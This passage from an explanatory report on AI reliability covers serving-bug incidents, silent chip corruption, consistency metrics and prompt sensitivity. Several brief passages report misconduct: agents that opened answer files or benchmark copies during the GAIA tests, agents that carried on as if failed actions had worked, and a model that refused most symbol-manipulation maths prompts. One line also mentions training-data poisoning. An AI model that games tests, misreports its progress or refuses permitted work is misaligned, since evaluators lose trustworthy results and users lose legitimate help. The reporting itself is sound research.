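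The second change contained a bug that only some sessions triggered. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. Servers also store their work on recent prompts, but delete it after a period of inactivity. From 26 March, if a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, so that resuming would take less computation. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but had less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also kept the servers from reusing stored work, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

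Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch this bug. To find it, a test would have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

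On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's words. The instruction was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers removed the instruction on 20 April.

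Because the changes reached different users at different times, they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it will have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and will test every system prompt change on each model separately. It will also add longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence. These measures should help most with faults like the one in the prompt. A gradual release would catch another idle-session bug only if someone compared resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones, because an overall average would dilute the effect.

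Anthropic also gave the code that contained the caching bug to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Reports from other providers

Other companies have had similar problems, although most have published less about them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation by OpenAI's Codex team into complaints about the coding agent. The team found no single large cause, but it found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and removed it. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose had also made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

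The Codex team had to check many possible causes that turned out to be harmless. For example, it found two extra newline characters in the text sent to the model and concluded that they did not affect performance. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Each flag can double the number of possible configurations, so nobody can test all the combinations of even a few dozen. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users, and Anthropic later promised to do the same for more of its staff.

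Settings can also change without notice. OpenAI (2026) records in its ChatGPT release notes that on 10 January it reduced the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster answers. It also unintentionally reduced the thinking time for a third setting, Extended, and did not restore it until 4 February. For those 25 days, users who chose Extended got less thinking time under the same setting name. The release notes mention the reduction only in the entry for 4 February. OpenAI says it adjusts default thinking times periodically.

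Several later incidents are known only from brief or second-hand accounts. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes the head of Codex saying in May 2026 that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance, but it reports no published explanation of them. In August, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), an OpenAI model intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers for about ten and a half hours. A customer's forum post that month, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, says OpenAI had acknowledged a fault that moved about 3% of some paying users' turns to a smaller model. OpenAI opened another investigation on 27 October, initially without naming a cause, according to its *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). These accounts show that the problem is not limited to Anthropic, but they can't show which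 company's service is most reliable, because a company that publishes more about its faults will appear to have more of them.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, found a fault that appeared only on busy servers. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's report, users of Zhipu's GLM-5 models saw garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. Engineers could not reproduce the problem in an ordinary test environment. When they imitated the production system and raised the load, it appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

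The main cause was that two requests could use the same memory at once. One group of machines processed prompts and wrote the intermediate results into the memory of a second group, which generated the answers. If a request ended early, the software could give its memory to a new request while data from the old one was still arriving. The new answer then continued from the wrong data. Zhipu made the software wait for confirmation that all old writes had finished, which cut the rate of anomalies from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. Zhipu handles hundreds of millions of these calls a day, so even the lower rate could mean hundreds of anomalies daily.

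Zhipu also found a way to detect such failures as they happen. Its servers use a fast method to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. Unusually few accepted guesses indicated garbled text, while unusually many indicated repetition. The servers now stop generating when too few or too many guesses are accepted.

Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes a more direct check on the same kind of memory. Cloudflare hosts open models on its own network and lets hundreds of requests share a GPU's memory. At its volume, even a one-in-a-billion mistake would occur regularly. Its software gives every block of memory a tag that changes whenever the block gets a new owner. If the tag does not match the one expected for a request, the server aborts that request, so the user sees a failure and can retry instead of receiving a wrong answer that might go unnoticed.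 The check reduced output by less than 1% in Cloudflare's tests.

### Chips that give wrong results

Engineers could fix all these faults by changing code or configuration. Hardware can also compute wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A defective processor core might multiply almost all numbers correctly but get a few wrong, perhaps only at a certain temperature or voltage. The program then continues with the wrong number. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a Google tool for testing processors, says that a defect often affects only one core on a chip. It also says that silent errors are more dangerous than crashes in many data centres, because engineers design most server software to survive crashes but not unnoticed corruption.

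A processor can produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers long associated such errors mainly with radiation, which can flip a bit at random in any chip. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that Facebook began to investigate in 2018 and found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data. Many of these errors were repeatable because they came from the particular chip. Error-correcting codes protect stored data, but they don't help if the arithmetic was wrong before the chip stored the result.

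Google has published the most useful rates. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) that about 5,000 in every million chips have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 in every million chips silently corrupt data. Across 11 computing platforms, this rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations were not clearly better. These are lower bounds because Google can count only the defective chips it has detected.

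A faulty chip fails intermittently. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor produced one wrong output about every 51 days of checking. Defective machine-learning accelerators had a similar rate, about one every 45 days, in checks during real training jobs. A short test will therefore usually miss the fault. On one widely used platform, a few days of testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, monitoring of suspicious events found 49%, and checks inside important software services found the remaining 10%.

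Finding the defect is harder still. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their manufacturers for detailed analysis, choosing the ones that seem most informative. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of those chips. Another 29% failed factory tests they had previously passed, which suggests that the defect had developed or worsened in use.

### Corruption during training

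Training a large model uses many chips for weeks or months. If one accelerator in a thousand is faulty and each faulty one makes an error every 45 days, a run on 10,000 accelerators will have an error every four or five days. This is a rough estimate, because operators remove the bad chips they find and some chips may fail far more often than the median. But it is close to what Google has seen. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports that silent corruption occurred every week or two in the training of Google's Gemini models and caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in the training of Meta's Llama 3. Neither figure includes undetected corruption.

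A wrong number in training can affect every later step, because each parameter update starts from the result of the previous one. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that permanent defects can disturb the updates without causing any visible failure, and says their cumulative effect on the finished model is still poorly understood. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) adds that even isolated cases of corruption may stop a model from learning properly or reduce its quality.

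The size of a fault's first disturbance to training is a poor guide to the eventual damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) compares the largest change in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, with the change that remains at the end. Some faults caused a large jump that later faded, while others biased later updates and did lasting damage. An operator who watches only for sudden jumps could therefore restart training after a harmless error and miss a harmful one. *TrainSDC*'s proposed protection kept results close to those of fault-free training when faults were sparse, and training still converged under dense faults that made an unprotected run fail.

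If corruption survives to the end of training, it becomes part of the model's parameters. Replacing the faulty chip will not repair the model, and every copy will have the same damage, even on hardware that works correctly.

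## How consistency across repeated runs is measured

Rounding differences, software bugs and faulty chips can make the same request succeed on one run and fail on the next. Testers have to run each task several times and count the successes to find out how much a system's results vary, but most published scores for AI agents come from a single run.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

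Two common measures use the same counts for opposite purposes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs on input x are independent and each succeeds with probability p_x, then for that input

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p_x)^k

pass^k = p_x^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its inputs. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the system can ever solve, and pass^k falls towards the share that it always solves.

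Pass@k suits code generation, because a programmer can generate ten programs, run automatic tests on them and keep one that passes. An agent handling an airline customer's refund request gets only one attempt, and the next customer with the same request expects the same treatment. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for this kind of work.

Since testers don't know p_x, they run each task n times, count c successes, and work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains only successes:

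C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, and this shortcut gives too high a figure on average. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

### Outcome consistency and the correlation between runs

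Pass^k depends both on how often a system succeeds and on how much its results vary. Outcome consistency is meant to measure only the variation. For one input x, it is (2p_x − 1)², where p_x is the probability that the system succeeds on x. The score for a test is the average over all inputs. An input scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the system succeeds half the time. The formula rescales the rate at which runs agree. Two runs on x have the same outcome with probability p_x² + (1 − p_x)², and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2p_x − 1)².

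The correlation between two runs on the same input also measures variation. Suppose a tester draws an input at random, runs it twice, and records each run as 1 for success or 0 for failure. If m is the mean success rate, the variance of a single run is m(1 − m). The probability that both runs succeed is the average of p_x², whereas it would be m² if the runs had nothing in common. The difference between these two is the covariance of the runs, and it is also, by definition, the variance of p_x across inputs. Dividing it by the variance of a single run gives

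correlation = Var(p_x) / (m(1 − m))

The correlation is 0 if every input has the same success rate, and 1 if every input either always succeeds or always fails.

Systems A and B represent these two extremes, with failures spread evenly over all inputs in A and confined to a tenth of them in B.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
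| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Correlation between runs | 0 | 1 |

System B scores better than System A on every measure that rewards consistency, but it fails as often. High consistency concentrates failures on particular inputs without reducing their number. If a company runs the same monthly report through System B and it works once, the company can trust the next four runs as well. Retrying after a failure helps only with System A.

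Outcome consistency also depends on the success rate, despite its purpose. In terms of the correlation, it equals

1 − 4m(1 − m)(1 − correlation)

A system with no correlation between runs scores 0 if it succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.96 at 99%. It also scores 0.64 at 10%, because it fails 90% of the time. The correlation itself does not depend on the success rate in this way, so it is better for comparing models of different ability.

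### Two models with nearly the same score

The largest set of repeated runs on recent models comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and had each model attempt every task 20 times. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools. A program then checks that the agent made the right changes to the company's records and no others.

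Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 on 65.4%, a difference within the margin of error, but GPT-5.4 was less consistent across runs of the same task. Li and colleagues do not report the correlation between runs on the same task, but it can be estimated from their standard errors, which reflect how much each model's success rate varied from task to task. After a correction for the limited number of runs, the correlation is about 0.82 for Opus 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. Two runs on the same task would therefore have different outcomes about 8% of the time with Opus 5 and 19% of the time with GPT-5.4.

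Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, as System A is, that figure would have been about 0.03%. The smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so it had mixed results on more than three-quarters of them.

GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.4, succeeded less often (58.3%) but had a correlation of about 0.85, so its failures were more frequent and more predictable. Some predictable failures may come from the test itself. If a check rejects a reasonable reading of a task, an agent that always reads it that way will fail every time.

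### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured more than outcomes. The version of their study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses two tests, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

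Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Further runs reworded the instructions, made tools fail, or changed the format of the data. The study summarises the results in twelve metrics, grouped under four dimensions. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, gives these ranges for the 15 agents, where 1 is the best possible score:

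| Dimension | What the metric captures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency | Similar use of time, money and computation | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
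| Robustness | Accuracy kept when instructions change wording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Predictability | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score, which combines the previous two | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39 | 0.88 |

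The final version corrects a mistake in the outcome-consistency score. The earlier formula, which still appears in a March 2026 copy of Princeton's *Methodology*, divided the variance of the five outcomes by the largest variance possible at that success rate, but it corrected only the first variance for small samples. Any task with mixed results therefore scored below zero, and the software rounded the score up to zero. As a result, a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. Under the corrected formula, they score 0.36 and 0.04.

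The new scores still slightly overestimate long-run consistency. With five runs, a task that really succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can never split evenly. Princeton chose the formula to describe the observed runs, and the formula is correct for that purpose.

An audit of the GAIA runs also showed that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, and that some went straight to websites that host copies of the test. The final results come from software that blocks access to both.

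### What the study found

Reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. It rose modestly on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Part of this gap may arise because outcome consistency depends on accuracy. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy had the lowest score, 0.55. A model that improves from rarely succeeding to succeeding half the time will usually score lower on this measure. Above 50%, further gains in accuracy tend to raise the score, so this dependence probably does not explain the lack of progress among the most accurate models.

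Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. An agent might search, read a file and run some code on every attempt, but in a different order each time. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a sign of unstable planning.

To test robustness to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the way people actually type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. Most of the frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models dropped sharply on GAIA. This is probably because τ-bench allows only a narrow set of actions, so a slightly misread request can still lead to the right one. On GAIA, which involves searching the open web, a different first search can change the rest of the attempt.

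Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate technical faults better than new wording, but their fault test was mild. The software disrupted 20% of tool calls but, according to the published pseudocode, automatically retried each disrupted call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would have ended in a failure the agent had to handle.

The agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration compares these ratings with success rates: a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and random ratings would score 0.5. An agent that always answers "70%" and succeeds on 70% of tasks has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help identify which tasks it failed.

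Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, though almost every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and no agent scored above 0.75. For every model except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, accepting only an agent's most confident answers on τ-bench was no better than accepting answers at random, and those two did only modestly better.

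Larger models had better calibration and robustness, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. The smaller models' lower accuracy could also have raised their consistency scores, and the study does not separate the two explanations. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but on τ-bench they were not significantly more consistent.

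In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, the newest of which was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. It did not include Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it did not show whether their high correlations on business tasks also appear on GAIA or τ-bench.

### Why computer-use agents give different results

A low consistency score does not show why an agent is inconsistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tries to separate three possible causes in agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. It tests the agents on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten.

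Random execution is one source of inconsistency between runs. One experiment reduced this randomness by setting the temperature to zero and using batch-invariant kernels, which remove the numerical variation caused by server load. Pass^3 rose for two small open models, from 0.125 to 0.180 and from 0.152 to 0.205, but fell for a third, from 0.222 to 0.166. All three models still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, since a desktop does not behave identically every time. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.61 to 0.56.

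Ambiguous instructions had a larger effect. An instruction can have several reasonable readings even though the program that checks the result accepts only one. An agent that picks a different reading each time will therefore pass some runs and fail others. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the checking program required, Pass^3 rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for GPT-5 and from 0.61 to 0.67 for Claude. For Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.38.

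Feedback during the task helped more. When an agent failed, a simulated user explained how its work differed from what they wanted, and the agent could retry up to five times. Pass^3 reached 0.63 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Claude and 0.63 for Kimi. When the agent learned only that it had failed, the figures were 0.56, 0.67 and 0.50, so some of the gain came from the explanation rather than the extra attempts. These gains are probably an upper limit for real use, because both the rewritten instructions and the feedback drew on the checking program. Real users often don't know in advance exactly what they will accept.

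The remaining cause was that agents chose different plans on different runs. Making an agent reuse one plan written in advance did not reliably help. Plans based on what had worked and failed in earlier attempts did better, and after two rounds of refinement GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Kimi's score rose by about four points, but Claude's fell slightly. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude, which tends to solve tasks with code, made changes that their feedback system did not detect.

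### How errors compound over many steps

The arithmetic for a run of separate requests also applies to the steps of a single task. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability q, and any error ruins the task, the success rate is

q^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. It would need to get about 99.9% of steps right to complete 90% of 100-step tasks.

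This rule is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its errors. A coding agent whose program crashes can read the error message and try again. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to about 90%. But the agent has to notice the error, and the action has to be reversible. Li and colleagues found that, averaged across models, 80% of failed runs were mainly due to the agent not recovering from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. In some of these runs, the agent continued as if the action had worked.

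The rule also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, point out that a confused agent tends to stay confused, and they expect this to speed up the decline on long tasks. It will if confusion prevents the agent from repairing its errors. But if any single error is fatal, clustering the errors raises the success rate, because more runs are error-free. In an extreme case, an agent that made an error at every step in 1% of its runs, and no errors in the others, would complete 99% of 100-step tasks.

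Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. In software engineering, the average score, which gave credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a person needs for a task is therefore a poor predictor of how quickly an agent's errors build up. Giving the agents a memory of earlier steps did not improve any of the ten models' performance on long tasks.

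Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a related question: do failures become more random as a model works for longer? They divided error into bias, the error in a model's average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. For a task that a model either passes or fails, the division is

1 − p_x = (1 − p_x)² + p_x(1 − p_x)

where the left side is the failure rate, (1 − p_x)² is the squared bias and p_x(1 − p_x) is the variance. Variance makes up 90% of System A's error and none of System B's. In general its share is m(1 − correlation).

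The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. The tests included science questions and coding tasks. The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different runs on the same question. The longer runs again had a higher share of error due to variance, although their accuracy was about the same. This does not prove that length causes randomness, since a model may reason for longer because it is already uncertain. Telling most of the models to reason for longer reduced the share slightly.

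As the Qwen3 models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, although this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues argue that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it, for example by combining answers from several runs. They predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Results on business tasks suggest the opposite for newer models. Variance made up only about 12% of the error for Claude Opus 5 and 28% for GPT-5.4, so most of their failures were repeatable. Repeatable failures don't necessarily mean that the models were pursuing wrong goals, because an agent that misunderstands a refund policy will also fail the same way every time. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because on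 multiple-choice questions Hägele and colleagues count switching between two wrong answers as variance, whereas pass-or-fail scoring counts both answers as the same failure.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models need separate measures of reliability because two agents with the same accuracy can still differ, as Systems A and B do. They accept that these measures would be redundant for a model that always succeeded, since it would also be perfectly consistent. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before consistency stopped mattering in high-stakes autonomous work. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that.

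The contrast between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 supports their reply at today's accuracy on business tasks, but the difference must shrink as accuracy rises. At 99% accuracy, two runs on the same task can disagree at most about 2% of the time, however the failures are spread.

According to the same post, reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but not necessarily slowly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. This is a reasonable guess, but their data cover too small a range to test it.

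Variation is sometimes desirable. A brainstorming tool that always gave the same ideas would be of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues say users can leave out any metric that conflicts with their purpose. They also suggest that agents could explore different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan once deployed. Even an agent that takes a different route on each run can succeed every time.

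The researchers acknowledge that two tests cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each test with only one set of agent software. Having only 26 tasks from τ-bench is a particular weakness, because extra runs cannot make up for a shortage of tasks when runs of the same task are highly correlated. For an agent with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8, five runs on each of 26 tasks give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and 100 runs on each would still give about 7.

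The overall score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and this equal weighting is also a choice. The score excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe harm. Rabanser and colleagues say that they chose the metrics before running the experiments, so that the results could not influence the selection, and that users can apply their own weights. However, the Brier score, which measures predictability, also rewards accuracy. An agent that always gives its true average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, even though its confidence ratings never distinguish a success from a failure.

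Different weights could easily change the order of the leading agents. The top agent on the dashboard scores 0.87 overall, but the next two, at 0.86 and 0.85, are both more accurate and more consistent in their outcomes.

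## How unusual inputs trigger errors in a trained model

Running a task many times shows how much a system's results vary, but it doesn't test other inputs. A model can succeed on every run of every test task and still fail when a prompt contains a particular punctuation mark, an irrelevant sentence or an obscure username. These hidden errors arise because training improves a model's average performance, which rare inputs hardly affect. Most are accidental, but an attacker can also plant one by adding documents to the training data.

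### Why average loss leaves gaps

Training reduces a model's average loss, or error. For a model f, this average is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input from the training data, Y is the correct output, ℓ is the loss on one example and E stands for the average. A kind of input counts only in proportion to its frequency. If one training image in 100,000 comes from an unusual camera, an image classifier that gets all of those images wrong adds at most 0.001 percentage points to its error rate. If no training image comes from that camera, its errors there add nothing at all.

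A model usually handles new inputs well because they resemble ones from its training. But a large neural network can fit the same training data in many ways, and these can lead to different behaviour where that data was scarce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on test data from the same source. They compare this to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions satisfy every equation and nothing in the equations shows which one is right. Arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting values of the parameters, determine which model the developer gets.

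### Shortcuts and random seeds

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in some situations that matter later. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink helped the network on test images from the same source but would not help a clinic screen unmarked lesions.

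In that case, reducing the average loss pushes the network towards the shortcut, since a network that ignored the ink would score worse. With underspecification, by contrast, a model without the shortcut would score just as well, but training does not favor it.

To measure underspecification, the researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the same images, changing only the random seed. They also repeated just the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary and altered images, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

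| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The 50 ResNets had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images. On pixelated images, their accuracy varied 24 times as much, and a model's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted how well it would do. But the differences between seeds were small compared with the drop in accuracy from 75.9% on ordinary images to 19.7% on pixelated ones. All 50 models did badly on pixelated images, so a better seed would not have solved the problem.

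In a medical example closer to real use, researchers made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the seed. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions gave similarly well-calibrated probabilities for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. Only 287 test images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

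Language models can differ in the same hidden way. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All had similar accuracy, but they differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between a version's associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

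These models are small by current standards, and developers are unlikely to train a frontier model 50 times to check for the same effect. The BiT results suggest that scale solves part of the problem. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on altered images, but its accuracy still varied more with the seed on those images than on ordinary ones.

### Formatting and wording that should not matter

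A user can write the same question in many equivalent ways, and training may have covered some of them much better than others. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the capital letters, spacing, separators and numbering in prompts for 53 tasks. It tested ten formats for each task and measured the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but on one task LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

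The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it overstates the difference a user would typically see. If scores follow a normal distribution across formats, two formats picked at random differ on average by about a third of the spread among ten formats, or less than three points. Even so, the choice of format could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time.

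Two years later, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an even smaller change in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*. Their prompts gave several worked examples before the question, and they varied only the character between the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the scores of three small open models differed by 18 to 29 points between the best and worst characters. Llama-3.1-70B was at least as sensitive as the 8-billion-parameter version.

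GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A tester who had not tried it would have thought the model much more robust.

Researchers do not fully understand why such characters matter. In a task that involved looking up an entry in a list, Su and colleagues found that good separators directed more of the model's attention to the relevant parts of the examples. Telling the model which separator to expect also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14 points.

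*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of 140,000 answers from four models, attributes much of the difference in accuracy between formats to answers that the scoring program could not parse. The model may have found the right answer but written it in the wrong form. A human reader would hardly notice, but the wrong form could still break software that expects a fixed layout.

It is less clear how far the problem has shrunk than either the old or the new headlines suggest. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes language models as highly sensitive to the form of a prompt, and says that training them to follow instructions raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity. One of its examples is a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

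Tests on newer models show smaller effects, at least for the best ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transformed the text of mathematics problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its performance on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models lost much more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Refusals are easy to notice, unlike wrong answers. Rewording also lowered the accuracy of several frontier agents in the Princeton study. These results don't directly show whether one badly chosen separator can still halve a model's score.

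Users can reduce the risk by writing better prompts. According to *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analyses 132,000 variations, prompts with higher average scores are also more stable when their style changes. The stable prompts typically used technical vocabulary from the relevant field and included explicit instructions about what to do. The link between higher scores and stability may be partly arithmetic, since scores close to 100% have little room to vary.

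### Irrelevant text

Extra text can mislead a model even when the original question is intact. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) challenges this interpretation with a new test. Apple had not released the altered questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 generated 945 similar ones, which produced almost the same drop as the originals. But many of the added clauses were ambiguous. In one, some goods had been on sale for €12 each a month earlier, which left the solver with two possible prices. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku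 4.5 lost at most two points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

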